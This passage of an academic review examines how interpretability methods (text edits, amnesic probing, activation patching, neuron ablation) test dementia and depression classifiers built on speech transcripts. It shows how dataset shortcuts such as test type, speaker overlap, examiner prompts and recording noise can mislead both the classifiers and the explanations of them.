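I am less convinced by the conclusion about information units. With all of them removed, BERT labelled 31 people as patients instead of 22. Accuracy barely changed because four newly detected patients nearly offset five newly mislabelled controls. If nobody's label moved the other way, nine changes in the same direction would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. I would also expect a shift towards "Alzheimer's disease" from a classifier that treats an empty description as a sign of dementia.

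But it could equally be a reaction to damaged text, since replacing 10% of words with synonyms raised the number labelled as patients to 29. Novikova measured how far each alteration moved the transcripts in BERT's representation, and deleting information units moved them less than any of the synonym replacements. This makes damage a less obvious explanation but doesn't exclude it. Deleting the same number of other words would have been a useful comparison.

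These results come from one 2018 model and one small dataset, as Novikova acknowledges. Newer models can behave differently. In *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested eight audio-language models, which process recordings as well as text. They gave the models Pitt recordings with a clean transcript, then with one that also showed fillers, pauses and corrections. When these annotations were added, the share of speakers that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni-7B labelled as impaired fell from 50% to 10%. Five other models also labelled fewer people as impaired, and the remaining two labelled nearly everyone as impaired both times.

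Showing most of these models more hesitation made them less likely to report impairment, the opposite of what a doctor would expect. This test doesn't replicate Novikova's experiment, because the models weren't fine-tuned for diagnosis and the annotated version also included a short explanation of the symbols, which may have affected the answers.

### Removing a concept from the hidden states

Editing text can't isolate everything a model represents. For example, removing "disorganised speech" from a transcript would also change the rest of the text, though a direction in the model's hidden states may correspond to it.

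Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed removing a property from the hidden states and measuring how the model's behaviour changes (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020). To remove a property that a linear probe can read, one trains a probe, subtracts its direction from every hidden state, and repeats with a new probe until no linear probe does better than chance. The model then continues its computation from the altered hidden states. When they tested linguistic properties in BERT, the accuracy of a conventional probe was not correlated with how important the property was to the task.

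If removing a direction changes the output much more than removing random directions, the model's output depends on something in that direction. However, that something may not be the concept in the probe's name. Take the earlier example in which a (the sink left out) and b (many fillers) always agree and the classifier outputs a. A ridge probe trained to detect fillers gives the two numbers equal weight. Subtracting its direction from the hidden state gives

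a′ = (a − b)/2, b′ = (b − a)/2

Both numbers are now 0 for everyone. The classifier labels every patient as a control, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, because the intervention also destroyed the information about the sink. A researcher would conclude that the classifier relied on fillers, although it never used them.

In this example, deleting the fillers from the transcripts would expose the mistake, because the classifier's output wouldn't change. Training the filler probe on people for whom fillers and omissions don't coincide would also help. Testing random directions shows whether an equally large disturbance has the same effect, but not which of two correlated features caused it.

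Finding no effect can also mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a model may have redundant pathways, so it can use a feature and still give the same output when that feature is removed.

### Patching hidden states from another transcript

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one that the same model computed for a different input. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) follows earlier advice to take the replacement from a real input, because zeros or averages can put the network in a state that never occurs naturally.

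For a dementia classifier, one could use two transcripts that differ only in whether the speaker said "stool" or "thing":

1. Run the classifier on the "thing" version and save the hidden state of that word at one layer.
2. Run the "stool" version, but insert the saved hidden state at the same position and layer.
3. Let the later layers finish, and record the new probability.

Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.80 when the text contains "thing" and 0.50 when it contains "stool", and the patch raises the 0.50 to 0.74. The patch has reproduced (0.74 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.50) = 80% of the difference. Repeating this at other layers and positions shows which ones carry the word's influence. If patching the word at layer 10 does little but patching the final token there does a lot, most of the information has already moved to the final token, and highlighting the word at that layer won't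 explain much.

Replacing a complete hidden state shows that the cause lies somewhere in it. To test one direction, researchers can replace only the component along that direction, but this patching can create an effect that the model would never produce on its own. The survey of sparse autoencoders describes a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. Roughly, the hidden state contains two numbers, c and d. The first, c, is 1 for patients and 0 for controls but has no effect on the output, while d affects the output but is normally 0 for everyone. If researchers patch a control's hidden state (0, 0) along the direction (1, 1), using the value from a patient's hidden state (1, 0), the result is (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because d is no longer 0, although neither c nor d contributed to the difference between the original outputs.

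A successful patch shows that changing the hidden states along this direction can change the output. To argue that the output normally changes this way, one also has to check that the patched hidden states resemble natural ones and that editing the text changes the same numbers.

### Interventions on clinical models

Little research has applied these methods to dementia classifiers. Zhao and colleagues believe theirs is the first causal study of individual neurons (single numbers inside a layer) in audio-language models that assess cognitive impairment. They asked each model to choose between "cognitively healthy" and "cognitively impaired". For each type of input, they took 15 recordings from each group that the model had labelled correctly and with some confidence, and selected the 0.5% of neurons whose activity differed most between the groups. They then set these neurons to zero and,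 for comparison, did the same with 20 random sets that matched the selected set's number of neurons in each layer.

Only five of the eight models were reliable enough for the experiment, and in three of them the selected neurons had much more influence than random ones. In the case with the largest effect, switching off the neurons that were more active for healthy speakers changed the answer to "impaired" for 88% of the healthy people whom the model had labelled correctly, compared with 16% for random sets. Switching off the strongest sets had almost no effect when the researchers asked about the speaker's gender instead, so it was not simply breaking the model.

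The intervention moved nearly everyone in the same direction and mostly kept them in the same order from least to most impaired. For the four strongest sets of neurons, adding one constant to everybody's log-odds would explain between 61% and 91% of the change. The neurons mainly affected how readily the model labelled people "impaired", and had much less effect on whom it ranked as more impaired. A test that counts only changed labels can't distinguish these two effects, so the changed labels are weaker evidence than they seem that researchers had found where the model recognises impairment.

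Zhao and colleagues could restrict the intervention to parts of the input in two models. In both, the intervention had the largest effects when applied to the question and answer options that followed the speech or transcript. Colouring the patient's words by the activity of these neurons would therefore miss most of the neurons' influence.

The study also shows that a probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the probed neurons influence the model's answer. Linear probes on the selected neurons separated patients from controls with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97, but probes on random sets of neurons did about as well, and a classifier that counted words and word pairs reached 0.91. Probes could read the diagnosis from neurons almost anywhere in the model, including those with little effect on the answer.

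Plantinga, Chen and colleagues (*From Black Box to Biomarker*, 2025) studied a detector for Parkinson's disease that uses recordings of people describing the Cookie Theft picture. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 64 features on the detector's summary of each recording. When they replaced the summary with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the detector's F1 fell by less than two percentage points, so the features together preserve nearly all the information its performance depends on.

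They interpreted individual features by correlating them with acoustic measures, such as how quickly the spectrum of the sound changes. These correlations can suggest what a feature represents, but they don't establish that the detector uses the acoustic property. Testing that would require switching off a single feature, or altering the property in the recording, and comparing the change in output with the change from other features.

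### A test of the probe direction

For the word scores of Jiang and colleagues, the obvious experiment is to shift the hidden states along the probe direction and see whether the diagnosis changes. With probe weights w, the shifted hidden state is

h′ = h + s·w/‖w‖

The number s sets the size of the shift. A sensible choice is the average difference between patients and controls along this direction, measured at the same kind of token, so that the shift stays within the range that occurs naturally. The experiment could then run as follows:

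1. Choose a layer with several layers after it, so that a change at one word can still reach the final token. Fix the probe and the highlighted tokens before looking at the test transcripts.
2. Shift the hidden states of the highlighted tokens, such as every `[//]`, towards "Alzheimer's disease" and then towards "control".
3. Repeat with several hundred random directions of the same size.
4. Repeat both at equally many tokens without highlights, and at the last token alone.
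5. Record the change in log-odds as well as in the label, since a confident classifier may respond without changing its label.

With 2,048 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with w by about 2%, so a shift of the same length along it moves the hidden state as far as the real shift does but barely changes the probe score. Random directions may still be too weak a comparison, because hidden states hardly vary in some directions and the later layers may ignore changes in those. A stricter comparison would use directions from probes trained on shuffled diagnoses, scaled to the same length. Like w, these directions are weighted sums of real hidden states, but they contain no systematic information about who is ill.

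Suppose shifting every `[//]` towards "Alzheimer's disease" raises the log-odds by 0.8, while shifting the markers along the comparison directions changes the log-odds by at most 0.1. The classifier's output then responds to the probe direction at those markers. If shifting ordinary words has the same effect, the effect isn't specific to the highlighted words. If the output changes only when the last token is shifted, the classifier may use the direction when it produces its answer, but the colours in the middle of the transcript don't explain the diagnosis.

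A positive result still needs to be checked by editing the text, because of the problem Makelov and colleagues identified. If the model normally uses this route, deleting the `[//]` markers should lower both the probe score and the predicted probability. If the shift affects the output no more than shifts along the comparison directions, the claim that these tokens drive the diagnosis through the probe direction has failed its most direct test, at least at that layer.

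Such a failure could well happen. Zhao and colleagues tried a similar shift, moving their selected neurons towards the average activity of one group or the other. The models' decisions changed steadily as the shift grew, but shifts of the same size in random directions did about as well. Without that comparison, the result would have seemed like a success.

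## When the words that drive the label are not signs of disease

An intervention can show that a classifier's output depends on a word, but not why the word is associated with the diagnosis in the training data. The word may be a sign of the disease, or it may be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in one dataset without being a sign of the disease. A faithful explanation highlights both kinds of word in the same way.

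In one test in the Pitt corpus, people name as many animals as they can in a limited time. If only patients take this test, a classifier can learn that a transcript reading "dog, cat, horse, cow" comes from someone with Alzheimer's disease. Token attribution would highlight the animals, and deleting them would lower the predicted probability of disease. This explanation would describe the classifier accurately, but it would be misleading as a description of the disease, because patients list animals when the test asks them to, not because they have dementia.

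### Who took which test

The Pitt corpus comes close to this, since TalkBank describes every test except the Cookie Theft task as "for the Dementia group only". But Mehdoui, Bouzid and colleagues (2025), in *Dementia Insights*, found that of 99 controls, two took the word fluency test, one the story recall test and one the sentence construction test. The table combines their figures with the transcript counts in *MEMOR-E*, assuming that these controls took each test only once.

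| Test | Patients' transcripts | Controls' transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie Theft | 309 | 243 |
| Story recall | 263 | 1 |
| Word fluency | 235 | 2 |
| Sentence construction | 236 | 1 |
| Total | 1,043 | 247 |

Jiang and colleagues report 1,044 transcripts from patients and 247 from controls, so they almost certainly used all four tests, but their paper describes all of its Pitt transcripts as Cookie Theft picture descriptions. The mix-up goes back at least to *Enriching Neural Models with Targeted Features for Dementia Detection* (Di Palo and Parde, 2019), which shares an author with the 2026 study. That paper reports 1,049 patient and 243 control transcripts in what it calls the Cookie Theft part of the corpus.

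How much could a classifier gain from this? Imagine one that labels every transcript from the other three tests "Alzheimer's disease" and is right about 80% of the picture descriptions. Of the 1,044 patient transcripts, 735 come from the other tests, and it gets all of those right. It gets the four controls wrong. Its results would be

correct labels = 735 + 0.8 × 552 ≈ 1,177

accuracy = 1,177 / 1,291 ≈ 91%

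A classifier that always answered "Alzheimer's disease" would be 81% accurate. So a classifier with ordinary performance on the one test that both groups took could reach an accuracy above 90%.

The 80% figure is realistic. *MEMOR-E* trained a classifier on the Cookie Theft transcripts alone and reached an accuracy of 79.2%, with a sensitivity of 74.1% and a specificity of 85.6%. With the other tests added, the accuracy is 91% and the F1, averaged over the two classes, is 0.86. In their revised version, Jiang and colleagues report an accuracy of 91% and an F1 of 0.87 for BERT, and 88% and 0.83 for their best Llama model.

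This is an inference from the counts, not a finding about those models. Two classifiers can get the same score in different ways, so the models may detect dementia by other means. Reporting accuracy separately for each test would help settle this, though only the picture descriptions include enough controls to measure specificity.

Jiang and colleagues tried to correct for the shortage of controls. For their best Llama model, they gave an error on a Pitt control more than four times the weight of an error on a patient, so that always answering "Alzheimer's disease" would no longer be a good strategy. This weighting makes the type of test a more useful cue. Labelling picture descriptions "control" and everything else "Alzheimer's disease" would be right for 70% of the patients' transcripts and 98% of the controls'. This rule uses only which test was given, yet its average accuracy across the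 two groups is 84%, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer.

### The same people in training and testing

The corpus also contains several transcripts from most people. Mehdoui and colleagues report that 194 patients gave 309 picture descriptions and 99 controls gave 243. Counting the other tests, there are about five transcripts per patient.

Di Palo and Parde divided the transcripts at random into training, validation and test sets. Jiang and colleagues held back 20% of each corpus while keeping the proportion of patients the same, and their main text doesn't mention keeping a person's transcripts together. Consider a patient with five transcripts, one of which is in a randomly chosen 20% test set. The chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is

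1 − 0.2⁴ ≈ 99.8%

For a control with two transcripts, it is 80%. The classifier would therefore already have been trained on speech from almost every patient in the test set, labelled with the patient's diagnosis.

Since a person's label rarely changes between visits, a classifier can get the label right by recognising the speaker. A patient might say "by golly" every year when he notices the overflowing sink. If an explanation highlights "by golly" and deleting the phrase lowers the classifier's output, the explanation is faithful, even though the phrase identifies the patient and is not a sign of Alzheimer's disease.

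It is unclear how much this raises the reported accuracies. Five short transcripts are not much to learn a person's habits from, especially when they come from different tests. Researchers could measure the effect by splitting the same corpus once by transcript and once by person, and comparing the accuracies.

### What the examiner contributes

Patients and controls may have different conversations with the examiner even when they all take the same test. *Is There Anything Else?* (2025) compared Cookie Theft transcripts from Pitt with those from the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study (WLS), which follows people who graduated from Wisconsin high schools in 1957.

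| | Pitt, dementia | Pitt, control | WLS, dementia | WLS, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns by the examiner | 6.10 | 3.16 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Average turns by the participant | 13.54 | 13.55 | 11.97 | 14.39 |
| Times examiners asked "anything else?" | 18 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

In Pittsburgh, examiners spoke nearly twice as often to patients as to controls. They also spoke more to patients with lower scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking, probably because those patients needed more encouragement to keep describing the picture. The number of prompts therefore depends partly on the disease. But a classifier that uses this number relies on an examiner's impression that the person needs help, and it may fail in a clinic where examiners stay quiet.

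The examiner's questions influence what the participant says, even when the examiner's lines are removed from the transcript. A person who hears "anything else?" may answer "no, that's all" or repeat words while going back over things already mentioned. If the examiner asks what the boy is doing, the natural answer begins with "he". A reader who sees only the participant's words could mistake the repetition and the pronoun for symptoms.

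*Is There Anything Else?* fitted a statistical model to the Pitt transcripts to predict dementia from features of the participant's language and the number of examiner turns. When the examiner took few turns, the predicted probability of dementia was about 0.1 for people who used few pronouns and 0.8 for people who used many. When the examiner took many turns, the probabilities were about 0.8 and 0.7 respectively, so pronoun use made little difference to the prediction.

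The variety of a person's vocabulary showed the opposite pattern, making little difference when the examiner said little. After ten examiner turns, the predicted probability was nearly 0.95 for people with low variety and about 0.35 for those with high variety. The same highlighted "he" can therefore be good evidence in one conversation and almost no evidence in another.

The study makes no causal claim, and these findings don't prove that the prompts changed how people spoke. Patients with more advanced dementia would speak differently anyway, and they also got more prompts. To separate the effect of the prompts from that of the dementia, researchers would have to vary the number of prompts at random.

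Its Pitt model also did badly on the Wisconsin (WLS) data. Only 13% of the people it labelled as having dementia had that label in the data, the same share as in the whole group, so a positive result was no better than picking people at random. Differences between examiners may be part of the reason. However, the researchers derived the WLS labels from a word fluency score, not a clinical diagnosis, and a model can easily fail when the meaning of the label changes.

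### How an explanation exposed a shortcut in depression interviews

Research on depression offers the best case for using explanations to find such problems. In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) studied a widely used set of interviews by "Ellie", an animated interviewer controlled by a person in another room. Ellie had 191 fixed prompts, including general questions, expressions of sympathy and requests to continue.

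Researchers in several earlier studies got better results by giving a classifier Ellie's lines as well as the participant's, and argued that her questions provided useful context. Burdisso and colleagues trained each classifier on only one side of the conversation. Longformer, a BERT-type model for long texts, had an average F1 of 0.72 with the participants' words and 0.84 with Ellie's. A second model, which represents words and interviews as points in a network, scored 0.85 with the participants' words and 0.88 with Ellie's. When the researchers labelled someone as depressed only if both versions of this second model did, F1 rose to 0.90, then the highest for any model using only the text of these interviews.

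Ellie's words can't be symptoms of the participant's depression, so the information in them must come from something else. The second model gives every word its own probability of belonging to the depressed group. Burdisso and colleagues plotted where the words associated with that group occurred in each interview. These words were spread throughout the participants' speech, but in Ellie's they clustered in a narrow band past the halfway point, where she asked about earlier mental-health problems.

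In one interview, the model relied on four of Ellie's questions. It did not use "have you been diagnosed with depression", which Ellie could ask anyone. If the person said yes, she asked follow-up questions, which revealed the answer. Burdisso and colleagues then checked where in the interview the revealing questions came by training Longformer on half of each interview. The second half of Ellie's lines gave an F1 of 0.84, as high as the whole interview, and the first half gave 0.60.

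The comparison between speakers had already shown that something was wrong. The word map showed where the problem was, which suggested a mechanism that the researchers could test. It also helped that anyone can see, without a theory of depression, that an interviewer's question isn't a symptom.

An earlier diagnosis is good evidence of depression, and any psychiatrist would take it into account, but a single question on a form would be enough to find out about it. People want an automatic system to detect depression from how a person talks, including in people who have never had a diagnosis, and the follow-up questions don't help detect it in those people.

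Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on two more datasets in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*. ANDROIDS contains Italian interviews in which a human interviewer says as little as possible. Longformer still scored 0.98 using only the interviewer's words, compared with 0.79 using only the participants'. The word maps highlighted questions about family, work and how the past week had gone. In E-DAIC, which has an automatic version of Ellie, the informative prompts included "How do you cope with that?" and "Do you still go to therapy?"

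The results on held-out test interviews were less consistent.

| Test set and model | Participant's words only | Interviewer's words only |
|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ, Longformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DAIC-WOZ, network model | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| E-DAIC, Longformer | 0.40 | 0.56 |

On the original DAIC-WOZ data, Longformer did no better with the interviewer's words than with the patient's. The earlier DAIC-WOZ figures came from only 35 interviews, and the researchers in the 2026 study also used those interviews to choose the best version of each model, which inflates the scores. The experiments show that a model can exploit the interviewer's prompts and that the prompts are sometimes more informative than the patient's words. They don't establish how much a model with access to both sides would use the prompts.

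The 0.98 for ANDROIDS may also come partly from speech-recognition errors. The dataset has no transcripts, so Watawana and colleagues ran speech-recognition software on the gaps between the participant's turns. In an E-DAIC excerpt they prepared the same way, the interviewer appears to say "Thanks for watching!", presumably a software error. If such errors are more common when gaps are long or quiet, the "interviewer's words" would also contain information about the participant's pauses.

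### Silence and background noise

Shortcuts in recordings can be even more extreme. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) names the problem after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. The researchers trained wav2vec 2.0, a model that takes sound as input, on Cookie Theft recordings from Pitt, using one recording per person so that nobody was in both the training and test sets. They also trained it on the same recordings with the background noise reduced and the volume equalised, and on Mandarin recordings of the same task.

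| Part of the recording | Pitt, original | Pitt, cleaned | Mandarin, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.2% | 82% | 81% |
| Participant's speech | 90.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% |
| Silences | 98.9% | 63.1% | 57.3% |

The model could tell patients from controls almost perfectly using only the silent parts of the recordings. Liu and colleagues joined each person's silences together and used only the first 35 seconds, so the total length of a person's pauses can't explain the result. Performance dropped sharply after the audio was cleaned, which suggests that background noise or other recording conditions differed between the two groups.

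In another experiment, they trained the model on the participants' voices and tested it on the examiner's. It gave the correct diagnosis for 83.1% of the Pitt recordings and 64.1% of the Mandarin ones. Given the silence result, the likely explanation is background noise, which everyone in a recording shares, although the examiners may have spoken differently to patients.

In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) looked for similar effects in five other collections. They compared the first second of each recording, which often contains no speech by the participant, with the silences and with the full recording. These are the weighted F1 scores with wav2vec 2.0 features.

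| Collection | What the classifier predicts | First second | Silences | Full recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended DAIC | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| TORGO | Dysarthria, a disorder of speech muscles | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

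The last row shows that a classifier can often recognise the recording site from the silences. Everyone in UCLASS stutters, so this row isn't about a disease, but the silences become a shortcut to the diagnosis when patients and controls are recorded at different sites.

The results in the other rows are more mixed than the Pitt result. In MDVR-KCL, the silences were much less informative than the full recordings with most of the features that Jouaiti and Ma tried. The depression score is not very impressive, because about 76% of the people in that collection are not depressed, and a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would have a weighted F1 of about 0.66. TORGO has only 15 speakers, so holding back a fifth of them leaves about three for testing. Full recordings were still often no better than silences, which is a warning, but these data can't show how large the problem is.

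Jouaiti and Ma also used an explanation to find a possible shortcut. Measures of loudness, which depend on the microphone, its settings and its distance from the speaker, had the highest Shapley values for TORGO. After they equalised the volume, F1 was 0.83, and the most important measures concerned variation in the sound of the voice. But dysarthria can itself make people speak too loudly or too softly, so equalising the volume may also have removed signs of the disease.

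A classifier that receives only text gets no sound from a fan or a bad microphone, so the 98.9% figure does not apply to the Alzheimer's transcripts. Noise can still affect a transcript indirectly, if a transcriber can't understand a word or software transcribes it incorrectly. The figure does matter for studies that give Pitt recordings to a model directly. The other problems in this section apply to text: which tests people took, whether the same person's visits ended up on both sides of the split, and what the examiner asked.

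### When mistakes in the transcript help

Automatic transcription turns some properties of the sound into words. Liu, Feng and colleagues, who had found the silence effect in Pitt, studied this in *Beyond Manual Transcripts* (2025). They ran 18 speech-recognition models on the ADReSS recordings, each before and after further training on similar speech, which gave 36 automatic versions of every transcript. They trained classifiers on each version.

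The classifier used 35 measured features, such as sentence length and the share of fillers, and had an average accuracy of 79.17% on manual transcripts and 85.42% on the best automatic ones. Transcripts from two speech recognition models gave the higher score, although one of the models got nearly 46% of the words wrong. The errors differed between patients and controls. Patients' automatic transcripts had fewer words, shorter sentences, and a larger share of fillers and repetitions than their manual ones. This is likely because the software drops words when speech is indistinct.

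The advantage is uncertain. Only 10 of the 36 automatic versions beat the manual transcripts with these features. With the best version, three more of the 48 test speakers were classified correctly than with the manual transcripts, and part of that lead will be luck because it is the best of 36 attempts. The recognition model with the fewest errors gave an accuracy of 77.08%, below the manual result.

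Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it makes highlighted words harder to interpret. If a classifier relies on a short, broken sentence, the patient may have stopped midway or the speech recognition software may have missed half of it. The disease may well make speech indistinct, in which case the software's errors would be a useful sign of it. But a doctor reading the transcript would look for a problem with grammar when the problem was with pronunciation. Updating the software could also change the classifier's cues without any change in the patients.

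### Why word highlights miss some shortcuts

Ellie's questions were easy to recognise as a shortcut because they were not the participant's words. Shortcuts are harder to recognise in a transcript of the participant's own speech, where the same word can be a symptom, a reply to the examiner or a product of the test.

| Words in the transcript | Possible sign of illness | Another possible origin |
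|---|---|---|
| "oh", "okay" | Stalling | Reply to an instruction |
| "that's all" | Giving up early | Answer to "anything else?" |
| "he", "it" | Trouble finding a noun | The examiner has just named the person or thing |
| "dog, cat, horse" | Loss of sentence structure | A word fluency test |
| A missing or garbled word | Indistinct or unfinished speech | A mistake by the software or transcriber |

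Di Palo and Parde's classifier labelled a healthy person as a patient, and they suggest that interjections typical of stalling caused the error. The transcript begins with several, including "oh you don't want me to memorize it", followed by "Oh okay". The researchers had removed the examiner's lines. With them in place, at least some of those words would probably look like ordinary replies to someone explaining the test.

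Tests of the classifier alone cannot show why a speaker said "okay." Deleting the word has the same effect on the output whether the speaker was stalling or answering a question, because the classifier receives the same token in both cases. Telling these cases apart requires information about the conversation.

Comparing attributions with word frequencies doesn't distinguish signs of disease from shortcuts either. *MEMOR-E* reports that fillers made up 6.38% of patients' tokens and 5.04% of controls', and that they received a larger share of the attribution in predictions of Alzheimer's disease (4.15% against 2.49%). It presents this agreement as a sign that the classifier learned genuine patterns in the language rather than spurious correlations. But words that act as shortcuts also differ in frequency between patients and controls, so they can pass the same check, as animal names easily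 would in the Pitt corpus.

Medical plausibility is a weak test too, because people can find a clinical reason for opposite results. In the *MEMOR-E* analysis, controls used more pronouns than patients, and the project links pronouns to coherent speech. *Is There Anything Else?* found that frequent pronouns were associated with dementia in its own selection of Pitt transcripts, which fits earlier research on patients who struggle to find nouns. Both explanations make sense, so a doctor could accept a highlighted "he" as evidence for or against dementia.

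A classifier can use cues that don't belong to any single word, such as the length of a transcript. In the transcripts that Di Palo and Parde used, the median length was 65 words for patients and 97 for controls. Some of the difference may come from the disease, and some from tests that ask for a single sentence. An attribution method has to assign the effect of length to particular tokens, so the reader sees a few coloured words and can't tell from them that length mattered.

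Highlights are therefore better at exposing absurd shortcuts than plausible ones. A safer check is to train a classifier on input that should contain no symptoms, as the researchers did with silences and with Ellie's questions. For the Pitt transcripts, that input could be only the examiner's lines, or only the name of the test. If this classifier does well, a shortcut is available, whatever the highlights look like. Proving that the original classifier uses the shortcut would still require intervening on that classifier.

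### Remedies and their limits

The task imbalance is the easiest problem to fix, because researchers can use only the Cookie Theft transcripts, though this discards more than half of the corpus. Keeping each person's transcripts on one side of the split is also easy. It stops the classifier from scoring better by recognising individuals, but it doesn't remove cues that many patients share, such as extra prompts.

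Researchers can match patients and controls on factors other than disease that affect the transcripts. ADReSS does not match on education or how much the examiner spoke. *Is There Anything Else?* tried to match the Pitt transcripts on both. After matching, examiners still averaged 4.38 turns with patients and 3.34 with controls, and many features of the participants' language remained unbalanced.

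Matching on prompts can also remove some of the disease's effects from the data. Patients who need no more encouragement than a healthy person probably have milder dementia. If a classifier does worse on the matched data, it may have lost a shortcut, or the remaining patients may be harder to distinguish from healthy people.

Testing on another corpus is a stronger check, since a speaker's favourite phrase or one examiner's habits are unlikely to recur there. A cue that works in several places, with different tests and examiners, is more likely to be a sign of the disease. But two corpora can share a shortcut. In the depression interviews, interviewers in different countries asked questions that helped predict the label. A classifier's failure on a second corpus is also hard to interpret if the labels differ, as they do between Pitt and WLS.

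A more thorough solution is to collect the data in the same way from everyone. *PROCESS-2* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a new British dataset collected this way from 200 healthy controls, 150 people with mild cognitive impairment and 50 with dementia. In one session on a computer or tablet, each person completed two word fluency tests and described the Cookie Theft picture. A virtual agent gave everyone the same instructions in the same words. The dataset has fixed training and test sets.

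This design addresses several of the problems in Pitt. Every group took every test, nobody has repeat visits, and no examiner decides how much encouragement to give. The three groups are also similar in age. The instructions in PROCESS-2 are the same for everyone. A virtual interviewer isn't enough by itself, because its follow-up questions can depend on the participant's answers, as Ellie's did.

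The groups also differ in sex, as men make up 70% of the dementia group but less than half of the controls. Some participants came through memory clinics and others through registers of research volunteers, and recordings took place in homes, clinics and community settings. If patients were recorded in clinics more often than controls, a model that takes audio as input could learn to recognise the room, although Pahar and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the ratio of speech to background noise. The dementia group is also small. It has only 50 people, ten of them in the test set, so each of those ten shifts the measured sensitivity by ten percentage points.

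Some participants had help from a clinician or companion, and the researchers kept the helper's speech in the transcripts because it reflects how people would use the system in practice. Several people typed the transcripts, and some of the files contain speaker labels such as "Pat:" and "Oth:" or notes such as "(2 seconds)". If patients needed help more often than controls, "Oth:" would predict the diagnosis. Researchers can check this before training a larger model by counting the labels in each group and testing how well a classifier does with the labels alone.

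## Whether an explanation can justify one patient's diagnosis

Suppose a research group has dealt with the shortcuts by recording everyone in the same way and keeping each person's transcripts on one side of the train-test split. It has also shown, by editing transcripts, that its classifier responds to vague nouns. A woman at a memory clinic then describes the Cookie Theft picture. The classifier labels her transcript "Alzheimer's disease", and the explanation highlights "thing" and "something". Her doctor has to decide whether this is a good reason to tell her she has the disease.

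### From the highlighted words to the diagnosis

The argument for telling her has several premises, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Premise | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The output depended on these words | Edits to her transcript and interventions on the hidden states |
| The words show how she speaks | The recording, including the examiner's side of the conversation |
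| Speech of this kind is a sign of Alzheimer's disease | Studies of many speakers in several places, including people whose memory problems have other causes |
| A positive result makes the disease probable in someone like her | The classifier's sensitivity and specificity in similar patients, and the share of those patients who have the disease |
| The highlighted words make it more probable still | A comparison of the highlights for correct and incorrect positive results |
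| The disease is probable enough to act on | Her history, other tests, and the harm that a wrong or missed diagnosis would do |

Probe accuracy isn't in the right-hand column, because a classifier can contain information that it doesn't use.

The first three premises can all be true of a healthy person. For example, she may have said "thing" all her life, while the classifier did respond to the word and patients with Alzheimer's disease do say it more often. We may learn little about one person from a real difference between groups. *Morphological Simplification in Alzheimer's Disease* (Kurdi, 2026) compared the structure of words in the ADReSS transcripts and found 19 measures that differed between patients and controls. The largest difference was that patients used fewer words with suffixes, but a randomly chosen patient would have a lower rate of these words than a randomly chosen control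 only about 71% of the time.

The premise about the positive result doesn't involve the highlighted words. If 99% of similar people with a positive result had the disease, the doctor would have a strong reason to believe the label, whatever the explanation highlighted.

### What a convincing highlight adds

To illustrate how much the highlighted words could help, suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%, and 10% of the people who take the test have Alzheimer's disease. Of 1,000 people tested, 100 have the disease, and 85 of them get a positive result. Another 180 positive results come from the 900 people without it.

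positive predictive value = 85 / (85 + 180) ≈ 32%

About two in three people with a positive result don't have the disease. The doctor then looks at the highlighted words for each positive result and finds some of them convincing. The next table, also illustrative, shows the probability of disease after this second look.

| True positives with a convincing highlight | False positives with a convincing highlight | Probability of disease if the highlight is convincing | Probability if it is not |
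|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 32% | 32% |
| 90% | 80% | 35% | 19% |
| 80% | 30% | 56% | 12% |

In the middle row, nine in ten correct results come with a convincing highlight, but so do most of the incorrect ones, and the probability rises by only three percentage points. In the bottom row, the probability rises to 56%. An unconvincing highlight is also useful there, because it lowers the probability almost to the 10% the doctor started with.

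The odds formula for a test result extends to this case:

odds of disease = odds before the test × sensitivity / (1 − specificity) × (share of true positives with a convincing highlight / share of false positives with one)

The last factor is 1 in the top row, about 1.1 in the middle row and about 2.7 in the bottom row. A convincing explanation is evidence for the diagnosis only if this factor is greater than 1, which means such explanations are more common among correct positive results than among incorrect ones.

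The correct factor for updating the odds is how much more common heavy use of fillers is in the classifier's true positives than in its false positives. The classifier has already used the fillers to reach its result, so the healthy people it labels as patients are likely to be those who say "uh" a lot. Fillers may therefore be just as common in the false positives as in the true ones, in which case the factor is 1 and the probability stays at 32%. If heavy use of fillers is twice as common in patients as in healthy people, a doctor who sees highlighted fillers might mistakenly multiply the odds by 2 and arrive at a probability of 49%.

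An explanation also adds no new measurement of the patient, since a program computes it from the same transcript and classifier. If the classifier's probability already reflected everything the transcript could reveal about the disease, highlighting words could not improve on it. Real classifiers fall well short of this, so a doctor who sees the highlights may be able to improve on the probability. For example, she may notice that the highlighted words are animal names and remember that the patient was taking a word fluency test.

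Checking a diagnosis by looking at the highlighted words works best when the classifier makes absurd mistakes. Its mistakes will often look reasonable, because a healthy person gets a positive result by talking like a patient. Di Palo and Parde's classifier mislabelled a healthy speaker, for example, and highlights on "oh" and "okay" would probably have looked like signs of stalling.

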